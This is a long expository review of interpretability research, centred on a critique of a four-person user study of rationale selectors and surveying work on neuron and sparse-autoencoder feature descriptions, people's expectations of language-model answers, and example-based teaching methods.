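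Looking at the grammar was sensible, since several of the published replacements introduce grammatical errors that may have affected the selector's output. But people also come up with reasons when they have little evidence. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), eight people saw reviews with only a model's predictive words highlighted. All eight were confused but still tried to explain why those words mattered, and their explanations were often speculative and differed from person to person.

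### How much 45 correct answers can show

The four participants scored 56 percent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. If all four had guessed, a score at least this far from 50 percent in either direction would occur about 31 percent of the time. The study therefore provides no good evidence that they did better than guessing.

It also provides little evidence that they did no better. The 95 percent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 45 to 67 percent. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Their expected accuracy is then

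k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.5 + k/2.

A score of 56 percent corresponds to knowing one answer in eight, and the top of the interval to knowing about one in three.

With 80 answers, participants needed at least 50 correct for the result to differ from guessing at the usual 5 percent threshold. The chance of reaching that score depends on how accurate they really were:

| True accuracy | Chance of at least 50 correct out of 80 |
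|---|---|
| 55% | 11% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 65% | 72% |
| 70% | 94% |

The study would probably have detected good understanding, but would have missed modest understanding more often than not. Compared with people who guess, people who are right 60 percent of the time are about one and a half times as likely to score exactly 45, and people who are right 70 percent of the time are about one fifteenth as likely.

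These calculations treat the 80 answers as independent, but they weren't, because a participant who found a rule, whether useful or misleading, would apply it to many questions. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the effective number of answers is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 questions each and a correlation of only 0.05, the 80 answers are equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 41 and 71 percent. The true correlation is unknown. If the four participants answered the same questions, the result also depends on those 20 sentences.

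The total may hide differences between participants. It would also be 45 if three people each got 10 answers right and one got 15. Someone who guesses has only a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more out of 20, although the chance that at least one of four guessers does so is 8 percent. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted curves, the average was middling because some people predicted well and others hardly did better than chance.

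### What a correct answer requires

A pair of sentences can serve as a question only if the selector gave them different masks. Otherwise, swapping the masks would leave the two options identical. The questions therefore come only from the minority of replacements that changed the selection.

This excludes the cases in which a simple rule works. Someone who assumes that a harmless replacement leaves the selection unchanged would be right about two thirds of the time for the relaxed selector and three quarters of the time for the sampled one, but users get no credit in the test for knowing this. The same rule often worked for participants in the GPT-4 experiment. Hong and Roth conclude that researchers should treat the choice of edits as part of the evaluation, because it affects both how hard the task is and how much an explanation seems to help.

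General knowledge of the selector doesn't help either. A participant may have learned from the examples that the selector tends to pick adjectives, picks about a quarter of the words and skips "the", but both options fit these rules equally well because they contain the same masks. To answer the published question, the participant has to know whether "strong" or "solid" makes the selector pick "face" and "remember".

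Most eligible pairs differ even less than that. Among replacements that changed the relaxed selector's selection, about 76 percent changed a single entry of its mask. For the sampled selector, the figure was about 95 percent. A user could predict 19 of 20 entries correctly in both sentences and still have to guess the answer. Choosing between two options is easier than writing out a mask, but the choice depends entirely on the entry that is hardest to predict.

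Participants might therefore score near 50 percent even on a selector that is easy to understand, such as one that marks every word on a fixed list. They might learn from ten examples that "strong" is on the list and "solid" is not, but that wouldn't help them answer a question about "story" and "tale". They would have to guess unless the questions reused words from the examples. A low score doesn't show that people can't understand the selector, because the score depends on what they can learn from ten examples.

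An experiment with an unusually simple model supports this. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and classifies a review by the weighted sum. Few researchers would call such a model opaque. After a short training, participants predicted its classifications correctly 53.1 percent of the time without explanations and 54.5 percent when the training had included highlights showing the weights. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

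The same participants had also learned something that didn't show in their predictions. Arora and colleagues asked them to edit reviews to make the model less confident in its verdict. On test reviews, which had no highlights, people who had trained with the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others. Arora and colleagues argue that a person may learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how they combine into a verdict. A participant in the selector study could likewise have learned a few of the selector's tendencies and still scored close to chance.

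### What the study left out

No group answered the questions without seeing the examples, so the results don't separate what participants learned from what they already believed. Random guessing would be right half the time, but people without examples may not guess at random. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test with partly covered photographs, people who saw no examples were right 60 percent of the time. People might also do worse than chance without examples if they share a wrong idea of how selectors behave. The 56 percent accuracy after ten examples could therefore be a rise from 45 percent or a fall from 60.

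Participants also had few opportunities to learn. They saw ten pairs, received no feedback during the 20 questions, and couldn't enter sentences of their own. Fifteen minutes allowed at most half a minute on average for each example or question, while Arora and colleagues' study lasted 90 minutes. Hase and Bansal's participants had reported difficulty remembering what they learned, so Arora and colleagues inserted one test review after every two training reviews.

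Zheng and colleagues also give only a single score, although they trained two quite different selectors. In the published question, "face" and "remember" are 11 and 13 positions away from the replaced word. Changes at words other than the replaced one were much more typical of the relaxed selector, so the question probably comes from that one. A typical question about the sampled selector would be whether it picks the old word or the new one. Someone might learn which words a selector prefers without learning how one word affects another 11 positions away, and a combined score wouldn't show this.

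The poster also states that the more accurate relaxed model is less understandable than the sampled one. Zheng and colleagues' measurements show that the relaxed model is less stable, but without separate scores for the two models, the user study can't show that people understand it less.

### The case for testing trivial edits

Zheng and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that their questions concern only small details. The edits are as simple as edits to a text can be, and most don't change the meaning. Someone who understood why the selector picks "face" and "remember" should know whether it would still pick them after "solid" replaces "strong". If they can't tell, their general rules about adjectives and selection rates describe what the selector tends to pick without explaining why. The selection changes in every pair in the test, though people would naturally expect it to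 stay the same, and such pairs are common.

The details also matter because the selector could use them to encode information. Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Label leakage means that knowing which words the selector picked gives more information about the label than the picked words alone. Feature leakage means that knowing which words it picked gives more information about the unselected words than the picked words alone. They argue that when the inputs are correlated with the labels, feature leakage implies label leakage. If the choice of "face" depends on an unselected "strong" or "solid" earlier in the sentence, the selection reveals something about that word, which may be related to the label. A person who knows only the general patterns in the selector's choices couldn't notice this.

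This gives researchers a reason to test small details, but it doesn't show that the selectors were encoding anything. Zheng and colleagues' main analysis left out replacements that changed the label. If they drew the test questions from that analysis, the unpredictable differences between the masks didn't affect the final label in any question.

How much the result shows also depends on who has the burden of proof. Researchers had described rationale models as interpretable by design, and Zheng and colleagues looked for evidence that people could understand the selector. They found none, even though the participants were trained and had only two options to choose from. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that people understand selectors. But Zheng and colleagues conclude that people do not understand them, which also requires evidence, and four participants are too few to establish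 it.

### What researchers have done since

Zheng and colleagues presented the study at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in July 2022. Zheng made the same argument about rationale models in a 2023 master's thesis, *An Analysis of Neural Rationale Models and Influence Functions*, and again called for more rigorous evaluation. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the user test, with these selectors or newer ones, or a detailed criticism of it.

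Later researchers have cited the paper for other reasons. Oosterhuis and colleagues list it among works that question whether selected features explain a prediction. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) also cites it, but is about how to train rationale models.

The closest larger study of people and rationales is *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), which tested the other half of the model, the step from rationale to label. In it, 110 online workers saw rationales covering between 10 and 50 percent of a film review and predicted the model's label. Longer rationales are easier to judge simply because they contain more words, so the workers also saw randomly chosen words of the same total length for comparison. They never had to predict which words the selector would pick.

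### A test that could settle the matter

A better test would include a selector that people can certainly understand, such as one that marks the words on a fixed list. Participants would see examples from either this selector or a neural one, without knowing which. Some questions should reuse word pairs from the examples in new sentences, because otherwise participants could not learn even the list. Giving another group the list itself would show whether people understand the questions and take them seriously.

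For each selector, researchers would assign people at random to one of four conditions:

- no examples
- ten pairs, as in the original study
- a hundred pairs, with feedback after each prediction
- the chance to enter their own sentences and see the selections, as Arora and colleagues' participants could do with verdicts.

The test should have two kinds of questions, scored separately. In the first, participants would say whether a replacement changes the selection, and half of the replacements would. In the second, they would match swapped masks to sentences, as in the original study. People should first check every replacement for grammar and meaning, so that participants aren't predicting what a selector does with bad English. There should also be separate scores for the relaxed and sampled selectors, and for changes at the replaced word and changes elsewhere.

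Researchers would need to compare participants' scores with those of simple rules. For example, if the selector usually picks more words in the original sentence than in the altered one, a person could beat chance by always choosing the option with more bold words in the original. Researchers could also train a small program on the same examples and give it the same questions. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier work that trained programs to stand in for people. If the program also failed after ten examples but succeeded after a hundred, ten examples probably contained too little information for anyone.

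Language models could also take the test cheaply, but the result would depend on which model the researchers used. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy at predicting answers by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Language models would therefore be useful for trying out the questions, but people need to take the final test.

The number of participants needed depends on the claim. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60 percent requires about 194 independent answers. With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.05 between a person's answers, that means about 19 people in each condition. If people are guessing, the same chance of showing that accuracy is below 55 percent requires about 620 independent answers, or about 60 people. Different participants should answer different questions, and the analysis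 should allow for differences between people and between sentences. Arora and colleagues similarly divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews and included the cohort in their statistical model.

If people learned the list from examples but still guessed about the neural selectors after a hundred pairs with feedback, Zheng and colleagues' conclusion would have strong support. If people failed on both, the problem would be at least partly in the examples or the questions. If people learned to predict the neural selectors from a hundred pairs, or by trying out their own sentences, that would mean the original participants had too little to learn from.

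## Predicting selections on new inputs

In Zheng and colleagues' matching test, participants scored close to chance on sentences that differed by one word. The researchers took this as "indicating more severity for completely novel inputs", meaning sentences that users have never seen. They didn't test this, since no participant had to say what the selector would pick in a single unfamiliar sentence.

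The inference is based on the idea that people predict new cases from the cases they know. A sentence with one word replaced barely differs from the original, so it should be the easiest new case to predict. Someone who can't predict the selection for that sentence should do even worse on one that has nothing in common with any example.

The weak step is the assumption that prediction gets harder as the new case becomes less similar to the known ones, because the difficulty also depends on how fine a difference the person has to predict. People in London can predict from the seasons that July will be warmer than January, but not whether one Tuesday in July will be warmer than the next day. Similarly, two sentences that differ in one word usually get almost the same mask, so predicting how their masks differ depends on one or two entries. When the person predicts the mask for a whole unfamiliar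 sentence, a coarse rule may be enough to get most of the words right.

### How far a coarse rule goes

Zheng and colleagues' figures for the sampled selector allow a rough estimate. They give the share of all words in the test sentences that are adjectives, nouns and so on, and the share of the selected words that belong to each class. The selector picks 23.1 percent of all words. Adjectives make up 10.1 percent of all words and 30.6 percent of the selected ones, so the chance that it picks any given adjective is

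0.306 × 0.231 / 0.101 = 0.70.

Zheng and colleagues don't report this rate or any of the calculations that follow, which use only their published figures.

| Part of speech | Share of all words | Share of selected words | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 10.1% | 30.6% | 70% |
| Adverbs | 5.8% | 12.9% | 51% |
| Nouns | 19.2% | 33.6% | 40% |
| Verbs | 14.3% | 16.6% | 27% |
| Proper nouns | 4.4% | 3.4% | 18% |
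| Pronouns | 4.9% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Other, such as "the" and "of" | 41.3% | 2.4% | 1% |

A user who predicts that the selector will pick every adjective and adverb and nothing else is right for about 81 percent of words, but predicting that it will pick nothing is already right for 77 percent. The adjective and adverb rule marks only 43 or 44 percent of the selected words, and 37 percent of the words it marks are not selected. It still does better than marking the same number of words at random, which would be right for only 68 percent of words and would find 16 percent of the selected ones.

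No other rule based on these seven classes gets more words right than this one, because adjectives and adverbs are the only classes that the selector picks more often than it skips. If the rule also included nouns, it would find more of the selected words (77 percent), but its accuracy would fall, also to 77 percent, because the selector skips three in five nouns.

Whether these results support Zheng and colleagues depends on the scoring. The rule makes about four mistakes in a twenty-word sentence. If the mistakes were independent, it would get the entire mask right for only about 1.5 percent of such sentences. Predicting exact masks for new sentences is therefore as hard as Zheng and colleagues expect.

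Knowing that the selector favours adjectives and adverbs is almost useless in the matching test, but it would help much more in an easier one. Suppose users see a new sentence twice, once with the five words the selector picked and once with five random words, and have to say which selection is real. If we treat each selected word as an independent draw, someone who always chose the selection with more adjectives and adverbs, and guessed when there was a tie, would be right about 83 percent of the time. So users may be able to make coarse predictions even when they can't make fine ones, much as people recognised typical images for a unit in an image network more easily than they predicted the effect of covering part of an image.

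Users could plausibly learn such a rule from ten examples. Ten sentences of twenty words contain about 20 adjectives, and the selector picks about 14 of them. They also contain about 83 words in the last class, and it picks about one of those. Users don't need to know the grammatical terms to notice that the selector usually picks descriptive words and rarely picks small ones.

The rule also relies on the more stable part of the selection. Adjectives and adverbs make up 43.5 percent of the selected words but only 23 percent of the words whose selection changed after a replacement. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the software never replaced adverbs and most of the sampled selector's changes occurred at the replaced word. The rule may work less well for the relaxed selector. Zheng and colleagues found its choices especially unstable for determiners and prepositions,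 so it must select some of these words, which the rule skips.

All of these figures come from film reviews, and the rule's 81 percent comes from the same sentences used to devise the rule. A user who applies the rule to other texts assumes that it describes the selector and not just how people write about films.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that examples from a single source can mislead people about how a model will behave on new inputs. BERT can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They ran these sentences through BERT and looked at the ten that gave a neuron its highest values.

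In the Quora collection, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they were about events and began with a date, as in "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they were about characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. The three sets suggest unrelated concepts, though each set on its own looks like good evidence for a simple one.

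To check whether this held for other neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences but in only 14 percent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real properties of the top sentences. However, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

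The annotators also judged top sentences for random directions. For these, the software gave each of the 768 numbers a random weight and ranked the sentences by the weighted sum. There is little reason to expect such a sum to represent a concept, yet both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets. So a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a component detects anything in particular.

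Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who reported anywhere from fewer than 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set.

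They also sorted the sentences of each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. Some neurons therefore track the same words across all four collections, but someone who studied only one collection couldn't tell which neurons those were.

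The comparison with selectors is limited because top sentences are extreme cases, while Zheng and colleagues showed ordinary examples of a selector's choices, which are less likely to be close neighbours. But their examples also came from one kind of text, film reviews. Reviewers often put their verdict into an adjective, so "picks adjectives" and "picks the words that carry the verdict" fit film reviews almost equally well. The two descriptions would predict different selections in a text that expresses its verdict in verbs, such as a complaint that a parcel "leaked" and "broke".

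Researchers have recently questioned whether neurons are as hard to understand as this work suggests. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as predictable and easy to summarize concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time.

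One of their neurons promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. A person who saw only the two inputs would probably find nothing in common between them, although the neuron does the same thing for both. This example makes neurons look simpler than Bolukbasi and colleagues' results suggest, but it strengthens their warning about inferring a component's role from the texts that activate it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues that people study a model's internals partly to anticipate its behaviour in unexpected situations. Success on familiar prompts would not be enough for that.

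### Descriptions written from top examples

Much of the recent work on language models studies features instead of neurons. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. There are far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers use software to collect the texts that activate each one most strongly and a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can then test whether the description holds for new texts, a test they have not applied to people's impressions of selectors.

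In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each description and write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the second five. Even by this lenient standard, descriptions written from top examples passed for only about 57 percent of one group of features in the model Gemma 2.

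Two cases from *SAEExplainer* (2026) show how a plausible description can fail. One feature had been described as "web development instructions", but new texts written to fit that description didn't activate it at all. The feature responded to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart. Another feature had been described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the description fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong prediction for almost every other verb of that kind.

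A correct description may also have exceptions that no example reveals. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, without using a description of the feature. They measured how many of these texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

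The new texts were a fair test. Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine examples and unrelated texts. The judges found 79 percent of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 percent of the genuine ones. People who had studied the examples would therefore have expected the feature to activate.

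One known cause is absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because a more specific feature for algebra activates instead. *DECODE* (2026) points out that such a feature looks consistent on its own, so tests that examine one feature at a time miss the problem.

However, Tian and colleagues' averages are high. New texts activated the feature 92 to 94 percent of the time in the smallest of the large autoencoders they tested, which had about 65,000 features, and 85 to 87 percent of the time in the largest, which had about a million. They had left out between half and four fifths of the features, mostly because these were rare or depended on a longer stretch of text, so the remaining ones were probably easier. For common, simple features, an impression from top examples usually holds for similar texts.

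A description based on examples carries over less well to texts that don't resemble them. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested descriptions of features on further passages that activate the same feature. Descriptions written from real passages covered 71 percent of these, while descriptions written from artificial passages, which a model had generated to activate the feature, covered only 38 percent. The artificial passages were less varied. By one measure, eight of them amounted to about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight real passages. Examples with too little variety can thus produce a description that is true but far too narrow.

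A feature can seem to do nothing just because the examples don't include an input that activates it. Researchers call a feature dead if no text in their collection activates it, and in some of the autoencoders that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, up to 29 percent of features were dead. They looked at which words each feature would make the model more or less likely to produce, and used those words to write new inputs. These inputs activated 62 percent of the dead features they sampled from one part of the model, but only 9 percent of those from another. Most of these features activated on just a single word or piece of a word after the marker that opens a text.

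This last problem takes a different form for selectors, because they pick words from almost every text. But their users also see a limited set of examples, and might conclude that a selector "never picks place names" only because the examples contained few of them.

### Expectations about a model's answers

The studies of features mostly test descriptions written by software. The largest body of evidence on people's predictions concerns models' answers to questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 judgements about 79 kinds of task, from economics and law to logic puzzles. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate.

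Most pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them and used more of those as the survey went on. When a version of BERT trained on the judgements was given one pair that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81 percent of the time. It also predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent). People thus seem to share a way of generalising, which resembles how they judge one another. They expect that someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one.

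Language models don't always fit this pattern. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer named Claire would play after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle about her teammate Alice, but it got that one wrong. It also answered a question on economics correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

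Mistaken expectations about a model matter when people use them to decide what to give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic, and its users know this. The second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but users who see it solve advanced problems will also give it elementary ones, so it will make more mistakes in practice than the first.

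To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them by a score that rewards justified confidence and justified doubt. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and let b be the probability of a correct answer that a person would expect. Each question contributes

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

and the total is divided by the highest possible one. A larger α puts more weight on the questions that the model gets wrong, as a cautious user would. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With the weights of a user who wants 99 percent confidence before relying on a model, it had the worst, 0.379, while the small model Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

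Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about more capable models. The evidence for a difference between models is weak, because the last two scores are close, the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations came from the trained version of BERT, not directly from people. The similarity between the models stands out more. At the cautious setting, the scores imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60 percent chance of being right on questions that it got wrong. Current models make different mistakes, so these figures may not apply to them.

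People generalise quickly even from a single case. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a game in which players see numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers fit it. People's judgements were close to those of an ideal statistical reasoner after one example, while GPT needed about four to come equally close. Generalising quickly helps when the concept is one that people find natural. But users of a selector will probably have a rule in mind after the first few examples, whether or not the selector follows anything like it.

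### Selectors on another kind of text

Even a good rule may fail when the texts change. Suppose a user's rule is wrong for a small share ε of words in familiar texts, but for a much larger share δ in some kind of text that is rare among them. If a new collection mixes familiar texts with an extra share λ of the rare kind, the rule's error becomes

(1 − λ)ε + λδ.

If the error is 2 percent on familiar texts and 60 percent on the rare kind, an extra 30 percent share of rare texts raises the overall error to about 19 percent. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a general result of this type for explanations that simplify a model. If an explanation does badly in a rarely visited region, a shift towards that region exposes the error even though the model itself performs as well as before.

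Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, measured how much selectors' own behavior changes on new data. They took the relaxed kind of selector that Bastings and colleagues introduced, trained it on one collection of reviews, and ran it on others without further training. The table gives the share of words selected, averaged over five training runs. The Treebank sentences are the film-review sentences Zheng and colleagues used, without the neutral ones. IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

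| Trained on | Treebank sentences | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank sentences | 56.8% | 39.5% | 32.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 16.8% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 14.1% | 4.7% | 7.4% |

A user who studied the IMDB selector on IMDB reviews might learn that it picks about one word in fifty. The user would then expect it to pick at most one word in a twenty-word Treebank sentence, but it picks about three. Knowing that both collections contain film reviews would not help the user predict this.

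The rule fails partly because some selectors keep the number of selected words roughly constant, not the share, as Chrysostomou and Aletras noticed. The Yelp selector picks about 11 words in a Yelp review and a similar number in an IMDB review. "About 11 words" and "about 7 percent of the words" fit reviews of typical Yelp length equally well, so we need texts of a different length to tell which rule is better. Neither a constant number nor a constant share fits the selector trained on Treebank sentences. It selects a smaller share of the words in IMDB reviews, but far more words in total because the reviews are so much longer.

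The table is also a reason not to apply one selector's rule to another. The three selectors picked 57, 17 and 14 percent of the words in the same Treebank sentences. Zheng and colleagues' relaxed selector, which uses the same method but different settings and five classes, picked 25 percent.

A user who checked only the labels might not notice these shifts. In 9 of 12 tests on a new collection, the rationale models did not perform significantly worse than a similar network that read the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models are usable on unfamiliar texts and still offer faithful rationales. That is a reasonable conclusion about the predictions, but they ran no experiments with people, so their results don't show that anyone could foresee the selections.

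They also tested models built by Jain and colleagues' method. With the best way of scoring the words, a model trained on Treebank sentences scored 88 out of 100 on both its own test sentences and Yelp reviews, on a measure that counts each class equally. A model trained on Yelp reviews scored 94 on Yelp reviews but 59 on Treebank sentences. A full-text model trained on the same reviews scored 87 on those sentences, so they were not especially difficult. Either the method picked the wrong words, or the predictor couldn't use them.

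Published examples of the word scores suggest why the choice of words changes. In "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", two models trained on film reviews gave most weight to "funny", while the model trained on Yelp reviews focused on "behavior", a word that Chrysostomou and Aletras consider more typical of restaurant reviews. In a grocery review that begins "Delicious and at a good price", the model trained on groceries favoured "delicious", and two models trained on music products favoured "good" and "would recommend". A user who had learned that these models favour adjectives could have predicted "delicious" and "good" as candidates, but not which one a particular model would select.

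## Ways to make a selector easier to understand

A user who has learned that a selector favours adjectives can often guess roughly which words it will pick, but not how a small edit to the text will change the selection. Several methods might help. Some choose better examples or replace examples with rules, and others restrict the selector, check it from outside or explain a model in words. Where researchers tested a method on people, the participants predicted labels or judged explanations, but did not predict which words a selector would pick.

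### Better examples

People learn more from an example when they can compare it with the right alternative. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used this idea in 1970 for programs that learn concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of blocks. An arch has two pillars with a gap between them and a roof on top. A plain tower isn't an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that a learner can't tell which difference matters. Two touching pillars under a roof lack only the gap, so they show that the gap is essential. Winston called such a case a near miss.

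*Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses near misses to explain rules that a program has already learned. Under one rule, A is a grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B. In the paper's family tree, Ian is the grandfather of Kate through her father Tom. The software replaces a condition with its opposite, looks for people who fit the altered rule but not the original, and ranks them by how many people it had to swap. Changing "male" to "female" leads to Kate's grandmother Jodie and takes one swap, because Jodie replaces Ian while Tom and Kate stay in place. Changing "parent" to "child" leads to Ian's grandson Mat, who is a more distant miss because reaching him takes two swaps.

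Rabold and colleagues then showed 73 people every pair of four explanations of "grandfather" and asked which of the two was more helpful. The general rule received 43 percent of the choices, an ordinary example 37 percent, the near miss 17 percent and the distant miss 3 percent. But when participants rated how well each explanation showed what the concept excludes, the near miss came first with 4.30 out of 5, against 2.95 for the rule and 2.62 for the example. Both results are opinions about the explanations, and how informed people feel is a poor guide to how well they predict.

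A near miss for a selector would be a pair of almost identical sentences where it picks a certain word in one but not the other. Software can find such pairs even if the selector's rule is unknown, by replacing words and running the selector again, or by searching more systematically, as Bayes-TrEx does for classifiers. However, Zheng and colleagues' participants had already studied ten pairs of sentences that differed by one word and still scored close to chance.

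The difference may be that Winston's learner could name what had changed. When "solid" replaces "strong", the two words differ in frequency, tone and the words they usually appear with, and a user can't tell from one pair which of these affected the selector. A more instructive set of pairs would vary a single property many times. For example, it could keep "face" in place and alternate favourable and unfavourable adjectives earlier in the sentence. If the selector picked "face" only after favourable adjectives, a user could learn that from a few pairs. If the picks followed no pattern, the user could at least drop that explanation.

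Bayesian Teaching replaces such hand-made choices with a calculation. It needs a model of the learner, a program that predicts what a person would conclude from a set of examples. The method shows each set with a probability proportional to the chance that this modelled learner, after seeing the set, gives the same answer as the model being explained. If there are only three possible sets, and they lead the learner to that answer with probabilities of 90, 60 and 30 percent, the method shows them with probabilities of 50, 33 and 17 percent.

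In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested this on 631 people. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one an image classifier had chosen. Some also saw two example photographs of each category that the method had selected. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that lead the modelled learner to the classifier's answer, and some saw both. The classifier was wrong in two thirds of the trials, so someone who always named the true category would have predicted its choice correctly only a third of the time.

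| Participants saw | Correct when the classifier was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Selected examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without help, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answers they would. The full explanation made them better at predicting its mistakes and slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. Most of this change came from the maps. Across all conditions, showing examples made no significant difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Selected examples helped people predict its answers better than random examples did when it was right, but not clearly when it was wrong, so the choice of examples matters more than their presence.

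Even the five-point gain may overstate what people learned about the classifier. The method picks examples for one photograph at a time, starting from the classifier's answer and favouring examples that point to it. A participant can guess that answer from the examples and still be unable to predict the classifier's answer to the next photograph unaided. Predicting what a selector will do with new reviews requires examples chosen for a whole range of sentences.

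Adapting the method would also require a learner that guesses masks the way people do. Yang and colleagues could use an image network because such networks label photographs much as people do. For selectors, a program trained on rationales that people marked might be a starting point, if users initially expect a selector to pick the words they would have marked themselves.

### Rules with measurable accuracy

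A user who reads examples ends up with a rule anyway, usually a vague one. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose writing the rule down precisely enough to test it. Zhou and Shah had also worked on the selector study. Their new method is for explanations that give each word a score, and they tried it with SHAP scores for a classifier of film-review sentences. In one favourable review, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that the classifier relies on strongly positive words. As a rule, this becomes: every word more positive than "memorable" has a score between 0.48 and 1. Three numbers describe the quality of such a rule:

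- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. Here it is 1.6 percent.
- Validity is the share of those words whose actual score lies in the predicted range. Here it is 3.1 percent.
- Sharpness measures how much the range rules out. It is roughly one minus the chance that a randomly chosen word's score would fall in the range. Here it is 99.8 percent.

The rule's prediction is very precise but almost always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4 percent but cuts sharpness to 28.6 percent, because most words of any kind score in that range. High validity alone therefore does not show understanding.

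Zhou and colleagues used these measures to test what a careful reader could learn from a few examples. They took 1, 10 or 30 sentences with their scores, used several fixed procedures to derive rules about positive words and about common words such as "the", and checked the rules on 1,910 other sentences. With ten sentences, only one procedure produced a rule that was right more than 80 percent of the time, and only for the common words. Making a separate rule for each word worked better, but it produced more than 500 rules from 30 sentences, and similar words had very different ranges.

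They also spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, using 300 sentences and a program that adjusted the ranges. The rules covered every word and were right for 89.4 percent of words in the other sentences, with a sharpness of 26.2 percent. Ranges that wide would be right for about 75 percent of words by chance, so even this effort produced only a crude understanding. It did reveal that common words often had noticeable positive scores, which casual reading might miss. This was apparently because removing a common word made a sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier rated ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

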